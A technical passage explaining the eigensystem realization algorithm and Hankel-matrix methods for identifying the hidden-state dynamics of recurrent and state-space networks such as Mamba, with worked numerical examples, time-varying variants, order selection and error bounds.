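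These properties apply to the layer's own output. The H3 architecture, which Gu and Dao mention, places such a layer between two gates, which multiply signals by factors that depend on the input. If an experimenter reads the response after a gate, C changes from step to step even though A is constant. The logits of the whole network generally form a Hankel matrix only if the network receives a constant input and all its layers have settled.

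### Responses that depend on two times

On a moving baseline, let A_t be the Jacobian of the update from step t to step t+1, and C_t the Jacobian of the readout at step t. A pulse at step s changes the outputs at a later step t by

Y(t, s) = C_t A_(t-1) A_(t-2) ... A_s E

with Y(s, s) = C_s E. The response depends on both the injection time s and the reading time t. Majji (2009), in *System Identification*, calls such matrices generalized Markov parameters.

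Ordinary text changes a recurrent network's hidden state, and therefore its Jacobians. In Mamba, Gu and Dao's state-space architecture for language and other sequences, the dynamics depend on the input by design, because B, C and a step size Δ are functions of the current input. The state matrix at step t is exp(Δ_t A), so a state variable for which A is -1 keeps a fraction exp(-Δ_t) of its value. It keeps 90 percent when Δ_t is 0.105 and 50 percent when Δ_t is 0.693. *Geometric SSM* (2025) describes this varying step size as Mamba's core innovation, and the other input-dependent parameters as fine-tuning.

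Gu and Dao illustrate the purpose of input-dependent parameters with selective copying, a task in which a network must remember certain tokens and ignore the irrelevant ones between them. A fixed convolution kernel does poorly because the tokens are randomly spaced, so the delay between a token and its copy varies. Input-dependent parameters let the layer keep some tokens and ignore others, but the layer is then no longer equivalent to a convolution. In Mamba-2, a later version presented in *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024), the state matrix at each step is a single number a_t times the identity. A perturbation in the state therefore shrinks by the product of these numbers over the steps between injection and reading.

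A Mamba layer's parameters depend on its inputs but not on its hidden state, so the layer is not time-invariant, but it is exactly linear in its hidden state for a given input sequence. The dynamics of a tanh network at a fixed point are time-invariant but only approximately linear. In a stack of Mamba layers, a pulse in a lower layer changes the inputs to the layers above, and therefore their parameters, so the response of the stack is no longer exactly linear.

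### A one-unit network with a Hankel matrix of rank 2

Suppose that a network has one hidden unit, which is also its output, and that the unit multiplies its value by 0.9 at even steps and by 0.5 at odd steps. A pulse of size 1 at an even step gives the responses 1, 0.9, 0.45, 0.405 and so on. An experimenter who treats these numbers as Y_0, Y_1, Y_2 and so on would build the Hankel matrix

H(0) = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 0.45]

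Its determinant is -0.36, so it has rank 2 although the hidden state has only one dimension.

The rank is correct for a time-invariant model of this sequence. *A gradient system approach for Hankel structured low-rank approximation* (2020) restates the result that a sequence with a rank-deficient Hankel matrix is the impulse response of a time-invariant system whose order equals the rank. Here each response is 0.45 times the response two steps earlier, and the model A = [0, 1; 0.45, 0], E = [1; 0.9], C = [1, 0] reproduces all of them. But the model describes the network poorly. Its eigenvalues are 0.67 and -0.67, neither of which is a multiplier of the unit, and its second variable only tracks whether the step is even or odd. For a pulse at an odd step, the model predicts a response of 0.9 one step later, but the true value is 0.5.

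Irregular multipliers can raise the rank further. If the unit multiplies its state by 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7 in turn, the first five responses are 1, 0.9, 0.45, 0.36 and 0.252, and their 3-by-3 Hankel matrix has rank 3. With suitable multipliers, a single unit can produce any sequence of nonzero responses that starts with 1. The rank of the Hankel matrix can therefore keep growing with its depth even though the state is one-dimensional.

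### Aligning the pulses at a common step

The repair is to choose a step t0 and inject pulses at several steps up to t0, each in a separate run. The experimenter injects at step t0 - j, for j = 0 to s-1, and reads the outputs at step t0 + i, for i = 0 to r-1. Block (i, j) of the resulting matrix is

Y(t0+i, t0-j) = [C_(t0+i) A_(t0+i-1) ... A_(t0)] [A_(t0-1) ... A_(t0-j) E]

The right-hand bracket is the perturbation remaining in the hidden state at t0, and the left-hand bracket maps it to a later change in the outputs. Stacking the left-hand brackets gives an observability matrix for step t0, and placing the right-hand brackets side by side gives a controllability matrix. The two-index matrix is their product, so its rank cannot exceed n.

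In the alternating network with t0 even, a pulse one step earlier arrives multiplied by 0.5, and a pulse two steps earlier arrives multiplied by 0.45. The 3-by-3 matrix is

[1, 0.5, 0.45; 0.9, 0.45, 0.405; 0.45, 0.225, 0.2025]

Each row is a multiple of the first, so the matrix has the correct rank, 1. Building it takes sm perturbed runs instead of m, but an experimenter who injects pulses at every step of a long passage can reuse the runs for many choices of t0.

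Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, study a closely related matrix, which maps all inputs before a given step to the outputs from that step on. If the layer's parameters do not depend on the input, even if they vary over time, the matrix's rank is the smallest state size with which any recurrence can reproduce the layer at that step. In input-dependent layers, the rank changes with the input and is only a lower bound on that size, because a recurrence with a state that small might need parameters that depend on future inputs. Their calculation fixes the layer's parameters at the values the actual input produced. A hidden-state pulse in a replayed run also keeps the parameters fixed, because it leaves the layer's inputs unchanged, whereas changing an input token would alter the parameters.

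Time-varying dynamics also make it harder to choose a sufficient depth. In a time-invariant model n steps always suffice, but there is no such limit when the matrices change. A layer could hold a value for 300 steps and output it only when a certain token appears, and a two-index matrix with r = 100 would not capture it. The outputs must extend past the events that cause the network to use what it has stored.

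The choice of what to predict also matters. *Discrete History Operators* (Zhou, Gao and Li, 2026) gives the example of a filter that outputs the sum of its last two inputs. The input histories 0, 1 and 1, 0 both give an output of 1, but if the next input is 0, the next output is 1 after the first history and 0 after the second. Predicting later outputs therefore takes one more variable than storing the current output. For the same reason, the two-index matrix needs rows for future steps as well as for t0.

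### Time-varying ERA

Majji's thesis develops a version of ERA based on two-index matrices. His adviser John Junkins and Jer-Nan Juang, one of the inventors of the original algorithm, collaborated on the research. At each step t, the method factors the two-index matrix by singular value decomposition into an observability matrix O_t and a controllability matrix K_t. Reading the outputs one step later, for the same pulses, gives a shifted matrix that equals O_(t+1) A_t K_t. The state matrix then follows from

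Â_t = O_(t+1)^† [shifted matrix] K_t^†

where † denotes the pseudoinverse, the least-squares counterpart of an inverse. The first block row of O_t gives C_t, and the first block column of K_t gives E. Repeating this at successive steps produces a sequence of models.

Each decomposition produces its own state coordinates, which makes the recovered matrices harder to interpret. If T_t converts the recovered coordinates at step t to the true ones, the method recovers T_(t+1)^-1 A_t T_t. Since T_(t+1) and T_t generally differ, the eigenvalues of this matrix need not be those of A_t. In a one-unit network, doubling the unit in which the state is measured at each step halves every recovered multiplier without changing any predicted output.

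Majji solves this by comparing the models in a common coordinate system. He multiplies A_t by O_t^† O_(t+1), which carries the new state back into the coordinates of step t. All realizations of the same responses then give the same eigenvalues, and in his simulations the true and recovered systems agreed only after this correction. However, the corrected eigenvalues may differ from the network's own multipliers, because they combine the change in the state with the change in how outputs depend on it. In the alternating network with r = 2, the observability matrices are [1; 0.9] at even steps and [1; 0.5] at odd steps, and the corrected values are 0.72 and 0.58 instead of 0.9 and 0.5. Majji leaves the physical meaning of the corrected eigenvalues for further work.

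The matrices lose rank near the beginning and end of a recording. Few earlier pulses are available near the beginning, so he adds experiments that start from different initial states. An experimenter who can write into every hidden unit avoids this problem, because pulses at t0 cover all directions. Few later outputs remain near the end, but the experimenter can continue the input sequence.

Engineers have used the method for nonlinear systems that follow a planned path. *Stochastic Feedback Control of Systems with Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2017) describes running parallel simulations with small changes to the control inputs, then subtracting the outputs of the unperturbed path, just as one subtracts a network's baseline run. *A Decoupled Data Based Approach to Stochastic Optimal Control Problems* (2018) also models deviations from a planned path, and assumes that the rank stays constant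 over the period of interest. That assumption may fail in a language model that stores information when it processes a name and discards it at the end of a sentence.

The amount of data required is another obstacle for engineers. *The impact of modeling approaches on controlling safety-critical, highly perturbed systems* (2025) explains that the method needs multiple experiments from nonzero initial states and multiple experiments with random inputs. Majji points out that the number of experiments grows with the length of the record, and gives this as one reason time-varying identification is not more popular. Repeated experiments are much easier with a network that a computer can reset and replay.

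### Testing for time-invariance

The two-index matrix can also be used to test whether ordinary ERA is suitable. In a time-invariant system, block (i, j) depends only on i + j, so all blocks on the same anti-diagonal (a line running from lower left to upper right) are equal. In the alternating network, the anti-diagonal for a delay of one step contains 0.9 and 0.5. For a delay of two steps, all three entries are 0.45, because any two successive steps include both multipliers. An experimenter must therefore compare several anti-diagonals, since the variation may not appear in a single one.

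To summarize the differences in one number, the experimenter can subtract the mean of each anti-diagonal from the blocks on it, then divide the sum of the squared remainders by the sum of the squared entries of the original matrix. The result is zero for an exact Hankel matrix. For the 3-by-3 matrix above it is about 0.033, so the typical deviation is about 18 percent of the typical entry. Repeating the measurement with another pulse size, or in higher precision, shows how much of the deviation comes from measurement error.

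If the entries along each anti-diagonal agree, the responses over that stretch of the run are consistent with time-invariant dynamics for the chosen outputs and injection directions. Responses to pulses in other directions may still behave differently. A stricter test is to fit a model to the responses to pulses at some steps and use it to predict the responses to pulses at others.

### Averaging over contexts

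An experimenter can obtain a single model for all inputs by averaging the responses over many texts and injection times. The averages depend only on the delay k, so they can be arranged in a Hankel matrix, and they correctly describe the mean effect of a small pulse. But the matrix has equal anti-diagonals by construction, even if the individual responses vary widely, so the experimenter has to test for time-invariance before averaging.

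After averaging, the rank of the Hankel matrix generally no longer gives the state dimension. Suppose a one-unit network multiplies its state by 0.9 at every step in some texts and by 0.5 at every step in others. If both kinds of text are equally common, the average response is (0.9^k + 0.5^k)/2. Apart from the factor of one half, this is the response of the four-unit toy network from the first section, which has two modes that decay at these rates. ERA would find two state variables in either case, so we cannot tell from the averages whether a network has one variable whose decay depends on the context or two variables with fixed decay rates.

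If the multiplier is instead 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability, independently at each step, the average response is 0.7^k and the Hankel matrix has the correct rank of 1. In a typical long run, however, the two multipliers occur about equally often, so the state shrinks by a factor of about the square root of 0.45, or 0.67, per step. The average decays more slowly because a few runs with many 0.9 steps raise it.

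Responses can also cancel when averaged. If a pulse along some direction raises a logit in half of the contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the average response is zero and the direction looks unobservable, even though the pulse changes the logit in every context. Averaging the squared responses would reveal the effect but discard its sign.

Stacking the responses avoids this cancellation. If several texts are identical up to step t0 and differ afterwards, the perturbation that reaches t0 is the same in every text, so the experimenter can stack the later responses from all the texts vertically in a taller two-index matrix. Each block row still depends on the same hidden state at t0, so the rank still cannot exceed n. The taller matrix captures directions that matter for any of the continuations.

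### Minimal nonlinear networks

In *Realization theory of recurrent neural networks and rational systems*, Defourneau and Petreczky (2019) look for a recurrent-network counterpart to the Hankel-rank condition for minimality. In their continuous-time networks, the state x changes at the rate σ(Ax + Bu), where u is the input and σ is the activation function. They assume that the input takes finitely many values and that σ and its derivatives satisfy a polynomial equation, such as σ' = 1 - σ² for tanh. Under these assumptions, they prove that a larger system whose equations are ratios of polynomials can reproduce the network's behaviour.

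For these networks, an algebraic quantity called the transcendence degree can replace Hankel rank. It is defined on a set of functions containing the map from inputs to outputs, all the map's derivatives along the allowed inputs, and the sums and products of these functions. The transcendence degree is the largest number of functions in this set that satisfy no polynomial equation among themselves. A network of this type can reproduce the map only if the transcendence degree is finite. If it equals n(1 + qN), where q is the number of input values and N is the number of auxiliary functions needed to describe the activation function σ, then no network with the same σ and fewer than n units can reproduce the map. For tanh, N is 1, so a network with 10 units and two input values is certainly minimal if the transcendence degree is 30.

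The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails it may still be minimal. Defourneau and Petreczky note that the larger polynomial system is usually not minimal. They give a second condition, based on a smaller system, that is easier to satisfy. Checking either condition requires computer algebra, and their worked example has two units. They expect the theory to be relevant to discrete-time networks, which their proofs do not cover.

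The Hankel rank at a fixed point is much easier to calculate but only describes behaviour near that point. Suppose a network has two independent units with multipliers 0.9 and 0.5, and its output is h_1 + h_2². If the constant input holds h_2 at 0, a small change in h_2 has no first-order effect on the output, and the Hankel matrix has rank 1. If the input holds h_2 at 1, the same change affects the output with slope 2, and the rank is 2. A low rank at one fixed point therefore does not mean that the network could work with fewer variables.

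If the pulses count as an additional input, any smooth model that reproduces the network's response to every input must also reproduce the derivatives in the two-index matrix. Those derivatives pass through the model's state at t0, so the model needs at least as many state variables as the matrix's rank. The largest rank over many baselines is therefore a lower bound on the model's size, though the minimum could be larger.

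### Hankel matrices of free trajectories

Many studies build a Hankel matrix without perturbing the system. They record an output y(1), y(2), y(3) and so on, and place overlapping stretches of the record side by side:

[y(1), y(2), y(3), ...; y(2), y(3), y(4), ...; y(3), y(4), y(5), ...; ...]

Brunton and colleagues use such a matrix to analyse chaotic systems, in a method called the Hankel alternative view of Koopman (HAVOK). The matrix's singular vectors are patterns over time, ordered by how much of the record they account for. HAVOK fits a linear model to the leading patterns and treats a weaker one as an external force. This force becomes large when the system's behaviour is strongly nonlinear. Brunton and colleagues explain that the same matrix leads to ERA if the record is the impulse response of an observable linear system.

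A network's ordinary outputs do not meet this condition, because they also reflect its inputs and its resting output. If a one-unit network relaxes towards a constant output of 2, with y(t) = 2 + 0.9^t, the trajectory matrix has rank 2 and the identified system has eigenvalues 0.9 and 1. Subtracting a baseline run that stays at the fixed point removes the spurious 1. A network that copies its input has no memory, but its trajectory matrix has rank 2 when the input is a sine wave. When a language model processes text, the statistics of the text affect the matrix in the same way.

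Control engineers can separate the inputs from the dynamics by stacking input and output records together. *A trajectory-based framework for data-driven system analysis and control* (2019) explains that, for a linear time-invariant system, the time-shifted stretches of a single recording can generate every possible trajectory if the input is varied enough. With m inputs and sufficiently long stretches of L steps, the stretches span a space of dimension mL + n if the model is minimal, so subtracting mL gives the state dimension n. *GREAT* (2024) points out that this representation fails if the system changes over time. In a selective layer, stretches from different parts of a text come from different dynamics, so a longer recording can raise the rank without revealing more state variables.

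## How the eigensystem realization algorithm computes a minimal model

ERA computes a model from responses that depend only on the delay k, using one singular value decomposition and a few matrix products. The block-Hankel matrix H(0) shows how many state variables are needed to reproduce the responses, and the shifted matrix H(1) shows how they change from one step to the next.

### The steps

The data are the Markov parameters Y_0 to Y_(r+s-1) of a network with p outputs and m injection directions.

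1. Arrange the Markov parameters in H(0) and H(1).
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of H(0).
3. Choose the model order d and keep the d largest singular values. Let S be the d-by-d diagonal matrix of these values, and let U and V contain only the d matching columns, so that H(0) ≈ U S V^T. If H(0) has rank d, this is exact.
4. Compute the state matrix A_d = S^(-1/2) U^T H(1) V S^(-1/2).
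5. Take the first m columns of S^(1/2) V^T as the input matrix E_d, and the first p rows of U S^(1/2) as the output matrix C_d.

The model's predicted response k steps after a pulse is C_d A_d^k E_d. Juang adds a final change of coordinates that makes the state matrix diagonal, so that each state variable is one mode. The input matrix then gives each mode's initial amplitude after each pulse, and the output matrix gives its pattern across the outputs. A mode with an eigenvalue λ between 0 and 1 decays with a time constant of -1/ln λ steps, and a complex pair of eigenvalues produces an oscillation.

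It is easy to make small mistakes in these steps. *Towards an improved Eigensystem Realization Algorithm for low-error guarantees* prints a formula that keeps the first rows of U and V instead of the first columns, which gives matrices of the wrong shape. One of its examples also has the numbering problem described earlier. The original system has no direct feedthrough, but the recovered model has D = (1.9691, 10.9295). This is exactly the product CB of the original matrices, so the first response went into D instead of the Hankel matrix.

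### A three-unit example

Consider a network with three hidden units, whose matrices are

A = diag(0.9, 0.5, 0.3), E = [1; 1; 1], C = [1, 1, 0]

The pulse adds 1 to every unit, and the output is the sum of units 1 and 2. The responses are 0.9^k + 0.5^k, or 2, 1.4, 1.06 and 0.854, the same as those of the four-unit toy network in the first section. With r = s = 2, these four numbers fill both matrices:

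H(0) = [2, 1.4; 1.4, 1.06] and H(1) = [1.4, 1.06; 1.06, 0.854]

The singular values of H(0) are about 3.007 and 0.053. Because H(0) is symmetric and its eigenvalues are positive, U and V are equal:

U = V = [0.812, 0.584; 0.584, -0.812]

Keeping both singular values gives

A_d = [0.738, -0.196; -0.196, 0.662], E_d = [1.408; 0.135], C_d = [1.408, 0.135]

The diagonal entries of A_d add up to 1.4 and its determinant is 0.45, so its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5. In the diagonal coordinates, each mode contributes 1 to the first response, as in the network. No entry of A_d is a network weight, because ERA's state coordinates differ from the network's. The third unit is missing from the model because it never affects the output.

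A larger matrix doesn't recover the third unit. With r = s = 3, H(0) still has rank 2, as it did for the toy network, and keeping its two nonzero singular values gives the same eigenvalues. With d = 3, step 4 would divide by zero. On a computer, the third singular value might come out as 10^-16 instead of zero, and the third eigenvalue would then depend on rounding errors.

### Why the model reproduces the responses

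Suppose the responses are exact and H(0) has rank d, the order of the minimal model. Let A, E and C now stand for any minimal realization, such as the one that keeps only units 1 and 2. As the first section showed, H(0) = O_r K_s and H(1) = O_r A K_s, where O_r has d independent columns and K_s has d independent rows.

ERA also splits H(0) into two factors, U S^(1/2) and S^(1/2) V^T. The columns of U S^(1/2) span the same space as those of O_r, namely the column space of H(0). So there is an invertible d-by-d matrix R for which

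U S^(1/2) = O_r R and S^(1/2) V^T = R^-1 K_s

The first p rows of O_r are C, and the first m columns of K_s are E. Reading off the corresponding parts of ERA's factors gives C_d = C R and E_d = R^-1 E. Substituting the factors into H(1) gives

H(1) = U S^(1/2) (R^-1 A R) S^(1/2) V^T

Step 4 removes the outer factors, since U^T U and V^T V are identity matrices, and leaves A_d = R^-1 A R. The recovered model is therefore the minimal realization in other coordinates, and C_d A_d^k E_d = C A^k E for every k, including responses later than those in the Hankel matrices. Four numbers were enough to determine the entire response of the three-unit network only because the minimal order is 2.

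For the same reason, ERA does not simply compute H(1) H(0)^†, where † is the pseudoinverse. That product has the right nonzero eigenvalues, but it has as many rows and columns as H(0) has rows. In the 3-by-3 example, its eigenvalues would be 0.9, 0.5 and 0. Juang shows that least-squares methods of this type don't minimize the number of state variables. He also warns that, without a way to detect the rank, they may work only if noise happens to fill the missing dimensions.

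Another version uses only H(0). Kramer and Gorodetsky (2018), in *System Identification via CUR-Factored Hankel Approximation*, trace it to Kung's work in 1978. Each block row of an observability matrix is the one above it multiplied by A. This version therefore takes two copies of U S^(1/2), deletes the last block row from the first copy and the first block row from the second, and finds the A_d that best maps the first copy to the second. With exact data and the correct order, this gives the same model as step 4, provided that U S^(1/2) without its last block row still has d independent columns. The 3-by-3 version of the example meets this condition, but the 2-by-2 version does not, because deleting a row leaves only one, which cannot determine a 2-by-2 state matrix. The two methods can also differ when the experimenter keeps too few variables. With only one variable in the 2-by-2 example,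 step 4 gives a decay factor of 0.738 and Kung's version gives 0.719.

### Why the model is balanced

In the recovered coordinates, the observability matrix over r steps is U S^(1/2), and the controllability matrix over s steps is S^(1/2) V^T. The Gramians are therefore

W_o = S^(1/2) U^T U S^(1/2) = S and W_c = S^(1/2) V^T V S^(1/2) = S

The controllability and observability Gramians are diagonal and equal, so pulses excite each state variable exactly as strongly as it affects the outputs. Control engineers call such a model balanced. In the three-unit example, both Gramians are diag(3.007, 0.053). The first state variable accounts for most of the response, while the second is weakly excited and has little effect on the outputs.

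Splitting S evenly between the two factors produces this balance. Putting all of S into one factor would still reproduce the responses, but a variable could then look important merely because of its scale. Balancing prevents this, so the experimenter can discard variables in a fair order.

It also makes models of different orders easy to compare, because one singular value decomposition gives all of them. Entry (i, j) of A_d depends only on the singular values and vectors numbered i and j, so the model of order 10 consists of the upper-left 10 × 10 block of A_d from the model of order 20, with the matching parts of E_d and C_d.

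The balance holds over the r and s steps in the Hankel matrix. Over infinitely many steps, the two Hankel singular values of the example would be 5.98 and 0.62, so the second variable is relatively more important than it appears in the short matrix. With noisy data, or after discarding variables whose singular values are not exactly zero, the Gramians of the model are only approximately equal to S.

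### Choosing the model order

Because measurement errors usually make every singular value nonzero, the experimenter has to decide which ones represent the network.

The simplest method is to look for a gap in the singular values. If δ is the largest singular value of the error in the measured Hankel matrix H(0), the error changes each singular value of H(0) by at most δ. Singular values that would be zero without error are then at most δ, and the smallest true nonzero one, σ_d, is measured as at least σ_d - δ. A threshold can therefore separate the two groups whenever σ_d is more than 2δ. In the 2-by-2 example, this holds for δ up to about 0.027. The experimenter can estimate δ by measuring the responses twice, for instance with two pulse sizes or in two number formats, and computing the largest singular value of the difference between the two Hankel matrices.

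A network's singular values may have no clear gap, because many of its modes may be weak but still present. Discarding a small singular value can then remove a slow mode that becomes important later. Suppose the experimenter drops 0.053 from the example because it is less than 2 percent of 3.007. The one-variable model predicts 1.98, 1.46, 1.08 and 0.80 for the four responses used to build it, close to the true values of 2, 1.4, 1.06 and 0.854. But at step 10 it predicts 0.095, and the true response is 0.350. The model approximates both modes with a single variable, so its decay factor of 0.738 lies between theirs, and its response decays faster than the slow mode.

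Kung's error bound has the same limitation. In the form that Kramer and Gorodetsky use, the error in any response contained in H(0) is at most √(d + m + p) times the largest discarded singular value. For the one-variable model the bound is 0.092, and the largest error in Y_0, Y_1 and Y_2 is 0.062. At step 10, which the bound does not cover, the error is 0.255.

Predicting responses not used in the fit is therefore a better test. The experimenter can build models of increasing order from the early responses, compare their predictions with later responses, and stop when the error no longer falls. Responses to two simultaneous pulses can be used to test whether their effects add.

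*Towards an improved Eigensystem Realization Algorithm for low-error guarantees* selects the order by output error, but measures that error on the same output it gives to ERA. The paper reduces a model of heat diffusion from 200 state variables to 6, and a model of an atmospheric storm track from 598 to 30. For the storm track, the best order was 30 with 300 time points but about 55 with 500 or 750. A model with 15 variables matched the full system well in the frequency domain. The right order therefore depends on what the model has to predict and how accurately.

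Engineers also use modal amplitude coherence, which checks each mode separately. After the change to diagonal coordinates, each row of the controllability matrix S^(1/2) V^T lists one mode's amplitude at successive steps. For a true mode with eigenvalue λ and initial amplitude b, this list should be b, λb, λ²b and so on. The coherence is the absolute cosine of the angle between the actual and predicted lists, so it is 1 for a perfect match. For example, if a mode has eigenvalue 0.3 and its amplitudes in the data are 1, -0.4, 0.7 and 0.1, the predicted amplitudes are 1, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.027. The coherence is then 0.70, so the mode is probably noise. Juang describes this indicator and the singular values as the two main guides for separating the system from the noise.

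High coherence does not prove that a mode exists in the network. The one-variable model above has a coherence of 0.9999, although no unit decays by a factor of 0.738. Coherence also becomes useless if the experimenter keeps as many variables as H(0) has columns, because the recovered A_d then maps each block column of the controllability matrix exactly to the next, and every mode has coherence 1 regardless of the noise. The Hankel matrix therefore needs considerably more columns than the model has variables for coherence to be useful.

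Keeping extra variables at first and discarding them later can reduce the effect of noise. In a simulated structure with five degrees of freedom, Juang and Cooper found that this made ordinary ERA about as accurate as its data-correlation variant, ERA/DC.

Software may leave the choice of order to the user. The python-control function *control.eigensys_realization* requires the order as an argument and returns the singular values to help the user choose it. By default, the Hankel matrix has twice as many rows and columns as the requested order, so changing the order also changes the matrix. In the three-unit example, requesting one variable gives a 2-by-2 matrix with singular values 3.007 and 0.053. Requesting two gives a 4-by-4 matrix whose nonzero singular values are 4.10 and 0.23. Users can compare orders fairly by setting the matrix size explicitly and keeping it fixed.

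### How small singular values magnify errors

Step 4 divides by the square roots of the singular values on both sides. It therefore divides an error in H(1) along the weakest pair of singular vectors by σ_d, which is 0.053 in the example, making the error about 19 times larger.

An error of less than 1 percent in a single response can make a network whose perturbations always decay appear unstable. If the measured Y_2 is 1.05 instead of 1.06, the recovered eigenvalues are 1.090 and 0.610 instead of 0.9 and 0.5. If it is 1.07, they are 0.825 and 0.341.

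Oymak and Ozay (2018), in *Non-asymptotic Identification of LTI Systems from a Single Trajectory*, prove a general bound for the Ho-Kalman algorithm, which uses the same formulas. Let H be the exact Hankel matrix with s+1 block columns, so that it contains both H(0) and H(1), and let Ĥ be the measured version. The norm ‖·‖ is the largest singular value, ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and σ_d is the smallest nonzero singular value of the exact H(0). If

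‖Ĥ - H‖ ≤ σ_d/4

then there is a rotation or reflection T of the state coordinates for which the recovered state matrix Â_d satisfies

‖A_d - T^T Â_d T‖_F ≤ 50 √(d ‖Ĥ - H‖) ‖H‖ / σ_d^(3/2)

The errors in the input and output matrices are at most 5 √(d ‖Ĥ - H‖). The matrix T is necessary because small errors can rotate the singular vectors without changing the model's predictions.

The theorem assumes that the errors are well below the weakest mode that the model keeps. Otherwise the theorem does not apply, and the algorithm may fail to distinguish that mode from noise. Because of the power 3/2, the bound is eight times larger when σ_d is four times smaller and the measurement error is the same. Choosing a lower order does not reduce the bound, because d in the theorem is the true order.

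The theorem holds for errors from any source, including rounding and the nonlinear distortion caused by large pulses, and it does not require the system to be stable. Oymak and Ozay show that ‖Ĥ - H‖ is at most √min(r, s+1) times the norm of the matrix formed by placing the Markov parameter errors side by side. A deeper Hankel matrix repeats each error more often, but it usually raises σ_d too.

The bound is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for estimating accuracy, because it is very pessimistic. In the example, ‖H‖ is about 3.30, and an error of 0.01 in Y_2 makes ‖Ĥ - H‖ equal to 0.01, which just meets the assumption. The bound on the state matrix error is then about 1,900, but neither eigenvalue moved by more than 0.2. For the bound to guarantee an error below 0.1, ‖Ĥ - H‖ would have to be below 3 × 10^-11. The bound also shrinks only with the square root of the error,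 while for small errors the actual eigenvalue shift shrinks roughly in proportion to the error. With an error of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the eigenvalues are 0.889 and 0.485.

Oymak and Ozay combine it with a bound for Markov parameters estimated from one long, randomly perturbed run. The error in those parameters falls as one over the square root of the record length, so the guaranteed error in the state matrix falls only as one over its fourth root. The bound for the Markov parameters requires a stable system. *Non-asymptotic Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems Using Multiple Trajectories* (2020) links this requirement to the use of a single run, and notes that such bounds worsen as the absolute value of the largest eigenvalue approaches 1. The requirement does not apply to a network that the experimenter resets before each pulse.

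A small error in the state matrix can cause a much larger error in its eigenvalues. The matrix [0.5, 100; 0, 0.6] has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.6. Changing the zero to 0.0001 moves them to about 0.44 and 0.66, because the two eigenvectors are almost parallel. Minster, Saibaba and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Algorithms for Eigensystem Realization Using Randomized SVD*, account for this effect by including the condition number of the eigenvector matrix in their bound on the eigenvalue error. This number is 1 if the eigenvectors are perpendicular and grows as they become closer to parallel. *Finite Sample Analysis of System Poles for Ho-Kalman Algorithm* (2025) likewise applies eigenvalue perturbation theory to Oymak and Ozay's result to bound the eigenvalue error.

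False instability has several remedies. Kramer and Gorodetsky prove that Kung's version gives a stable model if the responses decay to zero and the Hankel matrix is deep enough. Their method and ordinary ERA both gave unsatisfactory results on mouse gene data, which oscillated instead of decaying. In their simulations, Oymak and Ozay capped the singular values of the recovered state matrix at 0.99. Such a cap would be a mistake for a network at an unstable fixed point, where perturbations really do grow. Repeating the measurement more precisely is safer than forcing the model to be stable.

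### Dropping rows and columns

ERA does not need a complete Hankel matrix. Juang explains that the experimenter may delete rows and columns and choose the remaining delays freely, as long as the first block stays intact. H(1) must use the same selection as H(0), with every delay one step longer.

Deleting rows of H(0) only deletes rows of O_r, and deleting columns only deletes columns of K_s, so the derivation of A_d remains valid if both matrices still have rank d. The first block must stay because C_d and E_d come from it. Kung's version allows fewer deletions because it requires pairs of block rows exactly one step apart.

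The three-unit example shows the benefit. Keeping delays 0 and 2 and skipping delay 1 gives

H(0) = [2, 1.06; 1.06, 0.7186] and H(1) = [1.4, 0.854; 0.854, 0.6217]

The eigenvalues are again 0.9 and 0.5, but the smaller singular value of H(0) has risen from 0.053 to 0.121 because the columns are less alike. If Y_2 is measured as 1.05 instead of 1.06, the eigenvalues are now 0.888 and 0.475, whereas the original matrix gave 1.090 and 0.610. This calculation requires two more responses, Y_4 and Y_5.

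Engineers use this freedom to leave out noisy or broken sensors. In a network, an experimenter could omit outputs whose responses are smaller than the rounding error, or keep many early delays and only a few late ones. Lim (1993) uses a preliminary model of a structure to place sensors so that the Hankel matrix has full rank and the smallest possible condition number (the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value). For a network, the Jacobians at the fixed point could serve as the preliminary model for choosing outputs and injection directions in the same way.

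### Networks with thousands of outputs

The Hankel matrix H(0) has rp rows and sm columns, so it can become very large. For a language model with 50,000 logits and 4,096 hidden units, with r = s = 50 and 20 injection directions, H(0) has 2.5 million rows and 1,000 columns and takes up 10 gigabytes in float32. If the experimenter perturbs every hidden unit separately, H(0) has 204,800 columns and takes up about 2 terabytes. Most of these entries are copies, and storing only the 99 distinct Markov parameters takes about 81 gigabytes.

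If the logits are a weight matrix W times a vector of 4,096 numbers, every response lies in the column space of W and can be compressed exactly. Let Q be a matrix whose 4,096 orthonormal columns span that space. Replacing each Y_k with Q^T Y_k reduces it from 50,000 rows to 4,096 and doesn't change the nonzero singular values of the Hankel matrix. Multiplying the recovered output matrix on the left by Q gives the output matrix for the full logits.

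Juang describes a more general method, which he developed for small computers. It adds rows of H(0) together until the number of rows is only moderately larger than the model order, then decomposes the smaller matrix. The output matrix for all the original outputs is the first p rows of H(0) V S^(-1/2), where H(0) is the full matrix and V and S are the right singular vectors and singular values of the smaller one. Adding rows may also average out some noise. The resulting model is no longer balanced with respect to the original outputs, so it is less reliable for deciding which variables to discard.

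Minster and colleagues replace the full singular value decomposition of H(0) with a randomized one. The program multiplies H(0) by a random matrix with slightly more than d columns. Each column of the product is a random combination of the columns of H(0), so together they almost certainly capture its leading directions. The program then computes an orthonormal basis for these columns, projects H(0) onto it and decomposes the resulting small matrix. If the singular values fall slowly, one or two further multiplications by H(0) and its transpose improve the accuracy.

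The Hankel structure lets the program do these multiplications quickly and without building H(0). The entries of H(0) for one output and one injection direction form an ordinary s-by-s Hankel matrix. Multiplying this matrix by a vector amounts to a convolution, which the fast Fourier transform computes in about s log s operations instead of s².

In a time-invariant network, the experimenter could multiply H(0) by a vector without knowing the Markov parameters. The product is the output that follows a series of s small pulses, with each block of the vector giving the pulse at one step, so comparing one perturbed run with the baseline gives one product. Reverse-mode differentiation, the method used to train networks, gives products with the transpose. A model with 80 variables might then need a few hundred passes through the network, while perturbing every hidden unit separately takes 4,096.

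The CUR factorization of Kramer and Gorodetsky avoids reading most of the matrix. It approximates H(0) as the product of d of its columns, the pseudoinverse of the d-by-d block where those columns cross d selected rows, and those rows. The approximation works best when the determinant of the block is as large as possible in absolute value. In the 3-by-3 version of the three-unit example, the best choice is rows and columns 1 and 3, the same delays as in the reduced matrix above, and the approximation is exact. Finding the best block in a large matrix is infeasible, so the algorithm alternates between improving the choice of rows and the choice of columns.

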